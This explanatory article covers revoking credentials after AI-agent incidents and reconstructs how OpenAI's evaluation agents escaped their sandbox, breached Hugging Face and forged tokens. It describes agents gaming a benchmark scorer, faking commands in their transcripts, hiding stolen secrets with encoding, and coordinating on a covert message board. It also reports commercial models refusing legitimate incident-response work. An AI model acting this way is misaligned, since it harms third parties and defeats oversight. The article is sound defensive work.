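# Revoking the access an AI agent gained during an incident, and how fast it can be done

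## What an agent can hold, and what ends each kind of access

An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools, typically a command line, a Python interpreter and a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Much of that work takes place in systems that require a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, token, key or certificate. Agents sometimes end up with more credentials than their operators intended. An agent may break into a system to complete its task, or a person may use an agent to break in. Someone then has to revoke that access, which is a separate job from stopping the agent.

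Stopping the agent ends the process that was sending requests, but its credentials can still work, because the service that accepts them has no record of whether the program that first used them is still running. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, without further proof of identity, so a copy works as well as the original. An agent leaves copies behind during normal work, in the log of its commands, in scripts it writes, and in instructions it passes to other agents. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI found that its agents had posted stolen credentials to a shared message board, where other agents picked them up.

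### The kinds of access

Much of the vocabulary comes from OAuth, the standard for giving one application permission to act in another on a user's behalf. The token definitions below follow *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for US federal agencies and their cloud providers. The lifetimes of cloud credentials come from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, particularly its *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. The issuer is the organisation or service that created a credential.

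| Access | What it is | Who can end it, and by what act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret that a person or program enters to log in | The account's owner changes it, or an administrator resets it or disables the account | Usually works indefinitely |
| Session | A logged-in state that a service goes on honouring after the login itself | The service ends it, at the request of the user or an administrator | Lapses at the service's time limit |
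| API key | A string, usually long-lived, that a program sends with each request | The key's owner deletes it in the service's settings, or the issuer disables it | Often works indefinitely |
| Access token | A short-lived token that a program sends with each request | The issuer invalidates it, which has prompt effect only where the receiving service looks tokens up | Expires; Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend one hour at most |
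| Refresh token | A longer-lived token that a program exchanges for new access tokens | The issuer invalidates it, on its own initiative or at the request of the user or the application | Lapses when the issuer's rules provide, if they do |
| Temporary cloud credential | A set of keys that a cloud provider issues for a limited time | An administrator of the cloud account removes or denies the permissions behind it | Expires; AWS allows 15 minutes to 36 hours |
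| Signing key | The secret with which a service signs tokens; its holder can make valid tokens at will | The issuer withdraws the matching public key from its published list and destroys every copy of the secret | Works until the issuer retires it; Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend limits of 30 days to a year, depending on the system |
| Service account | An account that belongs to a piece of software, with credentials of its own | An administrator disables it, or strips its permissions and revokes its credentials | Usually works indefinitely |
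| Foothold | Something left in a system that gives a way back in, such as an added account, plugin, container or enrolled device | An administrator of the affected system finds it and removes it | Stays |

Ending one kind of access may leave the others in place. According to NIST's *Session Management*, a session depends on a secret that the service issues at login and that is separate from the password. Changing the password therefore doesn't end an open session unless the service ends that too. Access and refresh tokens can stay valid long after the session has ended. With single sign-on, one login with an identity provider opens many services, but the session with the provider and the session in each service end independently. A responder who closes only the provider's session may therefore leave sessions open in the other services.

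Some access is meant to survive a logout. Auth0's *Refresh Token with Token Flow (/oauth/token) Still Works after Back-Channel Logout*, a support article from a company that sells login software, describes refresh tokens that keep working after a logout has invalidated the session. Auth0 attributes this to the OpenID Connect standard, under which a logout should not normally revoke tokens issued for use while the user is away. This lets a calendar application synchronise overnight, but it can mislead a responder, because "log this user out everywhere" sounds like a complete remedy and may leave a refresh token that can be used to obtain new access tokens.

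The signing key is the worst item on the list to lose. Any other stolen credential gives the thief only its owner's access, and the issuer has a record of it. Someone with the signing key can forge a token for any user the system recognises, and the issuer has no record of the forgeries. Withdrawing the public key invalidates all the forgeries at once, but it also invalidates every legitimate token signed with the same key, so every user may have to log in again.

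### Tokens checked locally and tokens looked up

Whether an access token stops working when the issuer revokes it depends on how the receiving service checks it. Many issuers use signed tokens, most often JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT contains details such as the user it represents, the service it is meant for and its expiry time, along with a signature made with the issuer's signing key. The receiving service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, confirms that the token is meant for that service and has not expired, and then accepts the request. It does not contact the issuer about the individual token. Revocation changes neither the signature nor the expiry time, so a token revoked ten minutes earlier still passes these checks until it expires.

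Alternatively, the service can check the token with its issuer when a request arrives. The token can then be a meaningless string that points to a record the issuer keeps. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this exchange. The service sends the token to the issuer and gets back a short record whose one compulsory field, "active", is true or false. Once the token is revoked, the field is false and the next request fails, unless the service is still using a cached answer. The standard allows caching to reduce the load, so a service that keeps each answer for ten minutes may accept a revoked token for up to ten minutes more.

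A developer ran into this difference in testing and described it in *Am I revoking my access tokens correctly?*, a post on the forum of Okta, another seller of login services. The developer revoked an access token and queried the issuer, which returned "active: false", but the token still opened the developer's own application. The reply said that a service that validates tokens locally cannot detect a revocation, and suggested querying the issuer or issuing tokens that last only five minutes. Whether a revoked token still works depends on how each service that accepts it checks it, which the issuer's records do not show. The token's format does not settle this, because a service can also look up a signed token with the issuer.

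Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that practitioners typically consider centrally managed sessions, which rely on lookups, more secure. They say many systems do without them because central servers have historically had trouble handling the load of large decentralised systems, and because the arrangement seldom works across organisations. But when systems check tokens locally, cutting off every access token belonging to one user becomes, in their words, "extremely complicated if not technically impossible". Their compromise is to keep access tokens short-lived and have the issuer refuse the next refresh, so that access ends when the last access token expires.

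### Revoke, rotate, expire

Revoking a credential means withdrawing it before it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the OAuth procedure for this, which was designed mainly to clean up after a user logs out or uninstalls an application. The paper states that the procedure is not in general meant as a countermeasure to token theft, and some of its rules are awkward for incident responders. Issuers must support revoking refresh tokens but only "should" support revoking access tokens. The issuer also refuses requests from any application other than the one that received the token, so a company that finds somebody else's token in its logs cannot revoke it this way. A success code does not prove that a token was revoked, because the issuer returns the same code for a token it does not recognise, including a mistyped one.

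The rules make clear that the refresh token is the one to revoke. When an application revokes a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate all access tokens based on the same permission. If the application revokes only an access token, the standard allows the issuer to invalidate the refresh token too but doesn't require it. The holder can exchange a refresh token that is still valid for a new access token.

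Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one and disabling the old one. In routine maintenance there is a gap between those two steps. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend such a gap for signing keys, with systems accepting both old and new keys for a while so that nothing breaks during the change. After a theft, however, the agent's copy keeps working until the team disables the old credential. A team that has created new keys, distributed them and confirmed that its own software runs has finished most of the rotation but has not yet removed any of the agent's access. In an interview for Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo likewise urged companies to invalidate and destroy signing keys fully once they have rotated them out of use.

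A credential expires at a set time. Expiry is the only one of the three methods that works on stolen credentials nobody has noticed are missing, because it requires no action and no knowledge of the theft. It is weak against derived credentials, which a holder obtains by using another credential. An agent with a refresh token can replace each access token as it expires, so a one-hour limit on access tokens barely limits that agent's access.

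Temporary cloud credentials expire on their own, but an administrator can end the access they give sooner by removing the permissions behind them. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether the credentials themselves can be revoked. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that they "cannot be revoked", while AWS's page on disabling permissions tells customers that they can revoke them but must also change the permissions of the user or role behind them. Removing the permissions works because AWS checks them each time someone uses the credential, so a credential that is still formally valid no longer gives access. A role is a set of permissions that many people or programs may take on, and the procedure in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* denies access to everyone with a current session in the role, including legitimate users.

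### Exposure time

How long an agent's access lasts depends on more than the speed of revocation. The exposure time of a credential runs from the moment the agent obtains it to the last moment at which it works, and it has four parts:

exposure time = time to detect + time to list + time to act + revocation delay

Time to detect ends when somebody notices that something is wrong. Time to list ends when the credential is on the list of things to revoke, and time to act ends when somebody with the power to revoke it does so. The revocation delay runs from then until the last time a service accepts a request made with the credential. Expiry limits the sum of these four times, because a token that expires before anyone revokes it is exposed only for the lifetime it had left when the exposure began.

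In an invented example, an agent on a routine coding task finds an API key in an old configuration file at 02:00 on a Monday and starts using it. Staff notice an unusual bill at 09:00 on Wednesday, 55 hours later. They read logs for six hours before they find the key, and need another hour to find the colleague who can delete it. The service stops accepting the key five minutes after the deletion, so instant revocation would have saved only five minutes. The total exposure time is 62 hours and 5 minutes, and detection accounts for 89% of it.

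Token lifetimes matter more when people respond quickly. Suppose monitoring catches the agent in ten minutes, listing its access takes five and acting takes another five, and the agent exchanges a refresh token for a one-hour access token just before the responder revokes the refresh token. If the receiving service checks tokens locally, the agent keeps access for 80 minutes, 60 of which are revocation delay. An organisation that takes days to notice an intrusion therefore gains little from shorter token lifetimes, unless the tokens expire before the intrusion is detected. If it notices within minutes, token lifetimes may account for most of the remaining delay.

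### Granted and acquired access, and who is in a position to act

Time to list depends heavily on how the agent got the credential. Granted access is what the operator deliberately gave the agent. Somebody had to configure it, so there should be a record of it before anything goes wrong. Acquired access is what the agent found, stole, created or forged while running. The only evidence of it may be traces of the agent's actions, some of which may be on other organisations' machines. Granted access can also lead to acquired access. In the events before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had granted its agents a shared credential, and they used it to obtain administrator rights that the company had not granted them. Revoking everything on the operator's configuration list would have missed those rights.

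A responder's options for dealing with either depend on whether it is the agent's operator, a victim or the issuer of a stolen credential. The operator can stop the agent, read its logs and withdraw the access it granted, but has no control over a third party's password. A victim can close sessions, disable accounts and remove footholds on the system the agent entered, but usually can't see what the agent did elsewhere. The issuer can invalidate a stolen credential for every service that checks its validity with the issuer, but may not know about the theft until the operator or a victim reports it. An organisation can be in more than one of these positions. In July 2026, OpenAI was both operator and victim, since its agents attacked its own research systems, and Hugging Face was both a victim and the issuer of user tokens that the agents had found exposed on the internet.

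## One incident in full: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into a server inside the company, used it to reach the internet, and from there broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had to clean up its systems twice, and Hugging Face once. Both companies published timelines detailed enough to work out how long the agents held many of the credentials they took and, in some cases, what ended their access. All times are in UTC.

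Most of the agents were attempting ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Agents stuck on such a task looked for another way to get a passing score. Hugging Face, in a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by agents that had guessed the company might host the benchmark's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI gave the three researchers, who come from the AI safety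 organisations METR and Redwood Research, more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents did.

### The first round at OpenAI

The server was a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software packages. OpenAI ran it so that agents in sandboxes, which are isolated test environments, could install software without a direct connection to the internet. Many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential.

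On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others replied, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had found a way to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet for them. On the same day, agents using a separate web service found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to set up a repository and a small relay application on Hugging Face's site. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the later break-in, and its report mentions no attempt to get the six tokens revoked.

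A month later, at 20:15 on 26 June, the agents combined the shared credential with a flaw in Artifactory to obtain an administrator token. They created one administrator account at 20:28 and another at 20:37. At 23:01 they downloaded a plugin to the server, and by 29 June they were running commands through a plugin. Revoking the original token at that point would have left the accounts and plugins in place, any of which would have let the agents back in.

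OpenAI had an early chance to act on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about a program scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued until the agents overloaded the Artifactory server, which became unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found the plugins, an unauthorised account and unauthorised repositories, and they opened a security incident at 19:50. Later that day OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July.

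The agents' administrator access therefore lasted at most 221 hours, from the first administrator token to the rebuilt server. Once OpenAI had opened an incident, the response took less than five and a half of those hours. Most of the rest passed after the alert of 27 June. The monitoring tool had worked, and the people who investigated its alert understood a good part of what was happening, but they did not treat the agents' access as something to withdraw. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

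OpenAI dealt with what the responders had found by removing the shared credential from new research workloads, blocking the flawed parts of Artifactory and restricting the requests that agents could make. The unauthorised accounts and plugins presumably disappeared with the old server. At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

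At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new server came online, agents reached the internet through it. They had found another route that did not need the shared credential, so removing that credential did not stop them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), a chronology based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, the programmer Simon Willison reports that the agents re-established their message board through a part of Artifactory that required no login, writing messages in directory names instead of files. On 9 July the server also issued access tokens valid for a year to unauthenticated callers, but the agents failed to turn these into administrator access.

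OpenAI had also left the agents' means of communication out of the clean-up. The responders of 27 June had recognised the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of its existence or its significance in early July. Revoking access also could not remove everything the agents had gained. The agents that started the new board ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the old board and the internet route were open. OpenAI's later review found that this model had increasingly learned during training to probe its surroundings for unintended tools, so it could do the same on a clean server.

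### The credentials taken from Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI launched ExploitGym experiments involving tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the new message board between then and 13 July to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Any agent on the board could keep using a posted credential after the agent that found it had finished its run.

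The agents first set up bases outside OpenAI. One was a publicly accessible test application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. Another was a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. At 18:14 on 9 July the agents found the account's login details in a public archive of leaked text, and by 18:59 they were uploading files to the account. They used it until 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack tools.

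At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It checked that they allowed writing as well as reading, then posted them to the board.

The break-in at Hugging Face itself began the next morning, 11 July. At 04:38 one of the company's production servers returned its configuration to the agents, including live credentials. The credentials were on the message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. The agents did not run their own command on a Hugging Face server until 16:07. For eleven and a half hours they held production credentials but had installed nothing on the servers, so a responder searching there for malicious programs would have found none.

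From that afternoon the agents collected credentials quickly. Most of the times in the table come from OpenAI. Hugging Face published its own chronology, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of that chronology by the Italian technology company noze, gives the second time for the VPN key, which admits a device to Hugging Face's private network, and the time of the agents' last recorded action, 14:14 on 13 July.

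| Credential | When the agents obtained it | First recorded use | Time from theft to the agents' last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 user tokens | 10 July, 09:41 | Tested before posting to the board | 77 hours |
| Credentials from the first production server | 11 July, 04:38 | Reused later by another run; OpenAI gives no time | 58 hours |
| Code-repository key | 11 July, 19:32 | 12 July, 22:59 | 43 hours |
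| VPN key | 11 July, 20:18 | 11 July, 21:23 (Hugging Face); 12 July, 22:59 (OpenAI) | 42 hours |
| User-level token for the staff messaging system | By 11 July, 21:06 | 11 July, 21:06 | At least 41 hours |
| Application-level token for the same system | By 12 July, 16:18 | 12 July, 16:28 | At least 22 hours |
| Token-signing key | By 12 July, 09:50 | 12 July, 09:50, when a forged token worked | At least 28 hours |

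The agents set the code-repository key aside for later, and more than 27 hours passed before they used it to list Hugging Face's private code. Less than two hours after that, they were downloading the code. If Hugging Face had revoked the key at any time on the first day, it would have blocked that route to the code completely. But an unused stolen key leaves no trace in the logs of the service it opens, so the company would have had to notice the theft some other way. Hugging Face had about ten minutes to revoke the application-level messaging token before the agents used it.

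The agents used the signing key to forge tokens for Hugging Face's internal storage service, and on 12 July they used one of these tokens to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. Revoking every stolen token would not have prevented the download, because the agents had forged this token themselves.

Less is known about when each credential stopped working. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company had revoked and rotated the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and begun a wider precautionary rotation. It gives no time for any single credential. If the credentials from the first production server still worked when the agents took their last action, they were exposed for at least 58 hours. If the disclosure covers all of those credentials, they were exposed for less than six days. It is harder to tell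 when the 14 user tokens stopped working, because they belonged to customers. Hugging Face advised users to rotate their tokens as a precaution, so rotation depended on customers who might not read the disclosure.

According to noze, the last action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. The cut does not fully explain the end of the attack, which had been winding down for more than a day. Hugging Face recovered traces of 7,677 actions from 11 July, 3,892 from 12 July and 1,130 from 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, activity declined because many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the coordinators they identified, and because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

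Hugging Face could have responded faster. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. The company's monitoring systems detected signs of it but gave the alert too low a priority, so it never paged the on-call team, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. By 16 July Hugging Face had changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

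### Where the two companies' accounts differ

The two chronologies agree on the outline, but some of the differences affect what a responder would need to clean up. For example, in OpenAI's table, the agents held the VPN key for almost 27 hours before they enrolled a device in Hugging Face's private network. In Hugging Face's chronology, they enrolled one after 65 minutes. The companies are probably describing different devices. Hugging Face's earlier entry concerns one of its own compromised machines, while OpenAI's concerns the Modal sandbox. Hugging Face's account of the following day also describes the agents using that sandbox. A responder who had only OpenAI's table could miss the first device.

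Accounts also differ on how many devices the agents enrolled. Hatagale reports 181 enrolments over the whole campaign, while noze takes 181 to be the number of devices already on the network that the agents could reach. If Hatagale is right, Hugging Face had up to 181 unauthorised entries to remove from its network; if noze is right, it had 181 devices to check for signs of intrusion.

The companies' accounts also differ on how much control the agents gained over Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines managed together by Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers. noze reports that at 22:43 on 11 July a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights in several clusters because of a configuration error. OpenAI places the theft of what seems to be the same credential shortly before midnight, and describes the resulting access as equivalent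 to an administrator's but read-only and limited to an inventory of one cluster. But OpenAI states elsewhere in its report that the agents reached administrator-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours, so the narrower description may cover only one step. It would be safer for a responder to assume the broader access and replace every secret those clusters held. Hatagale counts 136 keys in one secret store alone.

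OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents changed a private source code repository, opened a draft request to merge a change and triggered an automated job. The request was closed without a merge, and its branch was deleted. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access and had opened such a request, but its review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. Both accounts could be true if the review covered only what remained after the branch was deleted.

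Hugging Face probably has better evidence than OpenAI about the Modal sandbox. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian's repost on a links site, contains long extracts from Hugging Face's chronology. According to these extracts, the company recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while it was stopping the intrusion, and used them to reconstruct events. The chronology shows the agents running commands with full control of the sandbox from 04:01 on 9 July, seven and a half hours before the first such access that OpenAI could confirm.

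Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Wijk and colleagues' own work with the transcripts is a better check. They also found that the user tokens were posted on the morning of 10 July, that the first disclosure from Hugging Face's servers came early on 11 July, and that the first commands ran there that afternoon.

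### The reused signing key

As the attack on Hugging Face was ending, agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's Artifactory server. At 08:46 on 13 July they used a new flaw to run code on the rebuilt server, stole its token-signing key, and forged an administrator token. Thirty minutes later they were using the token to list the server's users, groups and permissions. The first clean-up had shut out the accounts they created in June to preserve their access, but with the signing key they no longer needed accounts.

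No alert led OpenAI to the theft until 19 July, six days and three hours later. By then the agents had sent the key to an external site and left an encrypted copy in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The same part of the cache held the means of decrypting the key and the code for forging tokens.

On 19 July agents in another evaluation run found this material, decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which the server accepted. They ran on a different experimental model from the one behind most of the earlier activity. Even if OpenAI had stopped every agent involved in the original theft, the key would still have worked for these agents. Deleting the copy in the cache would have blocked this run, but not anyone who found the copy on the external site. To make all the copies useless, OpenAI needed to retire the key, and it could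 not have known to do so before it discovered the theft. Routine replacement would not have helped either, because the shortest limit that Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend for signing keys is 30 days.

### The second round at OpenAI

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests associated with Artifactory's cloud identities. The times below come from OpenAI's table of events.

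| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alert | – |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents have read 956 secrets from a cloud-hosted store | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 19 July, 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that hosts Artifactory | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
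| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the account created at 16:48 | 12 hours 52 minutes |

This response was far quicker than the one in June, when more than a week passed between the first alert and any revocation. Even so, the agents read the 956 secrets in less than half the time OpenAI took to begin stopping them. Those secrets included master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The agents also used cloud credentials to create public load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers. This may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet.

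Stopping the runs did not remove the new administrator account. It existed for 8 hours and 7 minutes, including 7 hours and 18 minutes after responders began stopping the agents. OpenAI does not report any use of the account in those hours, but it was one of many ways to regain access, because the signing key was still in circulation and hundreds of secrets had already been copied.

During the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated 6 pods and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by the agents, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served as the message board. A pod is the basic unit in which Kubernetes runs software, and some of the agents' pods had access to the disks of the machines they ran on. The agents may have created more than six, since according to OpenAI's table, agent-created pods and storage volumes had already disappeared at 17:11 the previous day.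 The table does not make clear whether the agents or the responders deleted them.

OpenAI's table gives a creation time for only three administrator accounts in the incident, and two of those were on the server that OpenAI replaced on 6 July. At least 21 of the 22 accounts therefore have no published creation time, so it is impossible to work out how long they were usable.

OpenAI gives no similar count for credentials. According to Willison's chronology, the company began revoking affected credentials on 19 July, but OpenAI does not say in its report when it finished replacing the 956 secrets or when it retired the stolen signing key. It made the key much less useful on 20 July by blocking research workloads from Artifactory, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began a complete rebuild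 of the cluster, its database and its storage. In early July, it had replaced only the Artifactory server.

Stopping the agents took longer than deleting their accounts. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym launches by 20 July, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down every workload that used the family of experimental models involved. On 29 July it found another version of the model still running with little traffic and shut it down.

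These figures come from OpenAI's account. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine the second round or the clean-up.

### The call of 20 July

For several days the two companies investigated the same agents without knowing it. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, when OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert about Artifactory, the company saw no connection between the alert and the breach.

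While investigating the second round, OpenAI's responders traced files to the Organization 1 account and preserved what the agents had stored there, including Hugging Face credentials. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to rotate the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already rotated two of them in response to its own incident. Willison's account of the August talk implies that all the credentials had already been revoked, but OpenAI's later report confirms this only for the two.

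Hugging Face then told OpenAI that its own investigation had found both the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. A week after the agents' last recorded action against Hugging Face, the two companies had good reason to think they were dealing with a single incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part the next day.

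## Listing what the agent obtained and deciding what to cut first

When the two companies compared their findings on 20 July, only OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and only Hugging Face had the logs of the systems the agents attacked. A responder listing everything to revoke can usually draw on five kinds of record.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript: what the model read and wrote during a run, often including its reasoning | Credentials the agent saw, including those it never used | Runs that nobody saved or searched; encoded output; what other agents did with a shared credential |
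| Tool-call log: the commands that the agent's software carried out | Exact commands and usually their times | What a script did after the agent started it; anything after the agent tampered with the software |
| Issuer's log: credentials the issuer created, and uses it could observe | New tokens and accounts, and the addresses that used them | Stolen credentials that nobody has used yet; forged tokens; tokens that other services check locally |
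| Cloud audit log: requests to a cloud provider's management systems | Secrets read from a managed store, permissions changed, machines created | Passwords read from a file on a machine; who was behind a shared credential |
| Files the agent stored elsewhere | Copies of stolen credentials, and tools for using them | Whatever the agent kept in other places |

Any one of these can cover very little of an incident. The security company HiddenLayer analysed two public repositories that the agents had used during the attack on Hugging Face. The upload times spanned 8 hours and 36 minutes, or 8% of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and only part of the activity in those hours passed through the repositories.

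Logs can also shorten the list of possible damage. The agents used a stolen password to log in to an internal Hugging Face database. The database's audit log showed that they changed nothing, and network traffic records ruled out bulk copying, but the password still had to be revoked.

### What a transcript adds

Responders never see the machine a human intruder works from, so they have to infer the theft from traces on the victim's side. But an AI agent's transcript shows a credential as soon as it appears in the agent's output, even if the agent sets it aside, as the agents did with Hugging Face's code-repository key.

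A transcript can also show when a credential stopped working. Wijk and colleagues quote several agents that Hugging Face locked out on 13 July. One posted on the message board that a token was now invalid. Another thought the error meant the server was overloaded and decided to wait. An agent whose token had expired wondered whether it could make a new one. That remark is worth following up because it may point to another credential that the agent still holds.

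Normally only the agent's operator or the company hosting the model has the transcript. If a criminal group runs a model on its own computers, defenders don't get it. Hugging Face had some of the agents' logs only because it retrieved them from the Modal sandbox.

Even the operator's transcripts may not show when the agent took each action, which makes it hard to match a command in a transcript to a login in an issuer's log. The roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues recorded only approximately when each run started and ended. OpenAI said that reconstructing the action times was not feasible with the time and computing power available, so the investigators devised their own approximate method.

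Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the run, partly because container resets had wiped the agents' recent activity. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the command that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A responder could run the same check with a random sample of suspicious logins. But transcripts with 90% of the activity could lack far more than 10% of the credentials, because one missing command may have printed a whole store of keys.

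At least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set, contained faked commands. The agents had replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the benchmark's scorer. The transcripts showed the agents preparing to fake commands. A responder who sees such preparations should rely on logs kept outside the agent's container for everything that happened afterward.

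Once an agent has posted a credential to a shared message board, its own transcript no longer shows everything done with that credential, so the responder needs one list for the whole group of agents. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files on the board and decoded 4,489 (77%). They opened far fewer, and any file they didn't open could contain a credential.

### Decoding the logs at Hugging Face

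Hugging Face matched the sandbox logs with records from its own dataset servers and public interface. Its replay of the incident contains 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups, too many to reconstruct by hand. The company first gave the work to developer-hosted commercial AI models, which noze and Hatagale identify as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models refused much of the work. According to Hugging Face, the providers' safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker.

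The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, none of the stolen credentials in the logs went to an outside company.

The agents had cut much of their stolen data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. The scrambling method, XOR, flips a bit of the data wherever the key has a 1. With the key 00101101, for example, the letter "h" becomes "E", so a scanner searching for "hf_", the opening characters of a Hugging Face token, would miss the scrambled tokens. But the agents had leaked their key across the logs, and GLM-5.2 recovered it. Hugging Face could then decode about four times as many secrets as a plain scan had found. Hatagale reports that most were JWTs and platform tokens.

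The plain scan had therefore found only about a quarter of the secrets. A team that revoked only what the scan found would have left the other three quarters working. The scan's share may have been even lower, because the company deciphered "most" of the encoded material, according to the extracts reposted by skybrian, and the rest may have contained more secrets.

Independent researchers provided a partial check on Hugging Face's list in September 2026. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they found almost a million links that the agents had created with a public link-shortening service. Each link held a fragment of data and the address of the next link. The researchers reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads, which used hundreds of encodings. Some payloads were encrypted with keys stored in other chains of links. The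 contents included Hugging Face keys, and the links had been public for over two months.

Hugging Face had not known about this set of links. It told the researchers that the payloads duplicated ones from its own investigation, and that it had revoked the credentials in July. This suggests that its list was thorough, although the evidence depends on the company's own comparison and covers only what the researchers could decode. The case also shows why revoking credentials matters more than hunting for copies, since the keys in those links had stopped working before anyone at Hugging Face knew the links existed.

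### How Anthropic's first search missed an incident

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had broken into anything during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. Unlike Hugging Face, the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything, and without the transcripts they might never have known that they had credentials to replace.

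The search was fast because AI agents did it, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed set. That incident happened in January, so anything the model obtained then could have remained usable for about seven months before the company knew to look.

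Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, including training runs and the logs of agents working for other agents. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

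Finding the known incidents again suggests that the method works for similar cases, but it is weaker evidence that the method works for other kinds. For example, a filter for internet access could miss an agent that uses stolen credentials only inside its operator's network, as OpenAI's agents did when they first took over Artifactory.

The model that reads the transcripts can also be misled. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed its most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the target was simulated. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. For an inventory, it is probably safer to have a model extract every credential and successful login than to ask it whether a run looks harmful.

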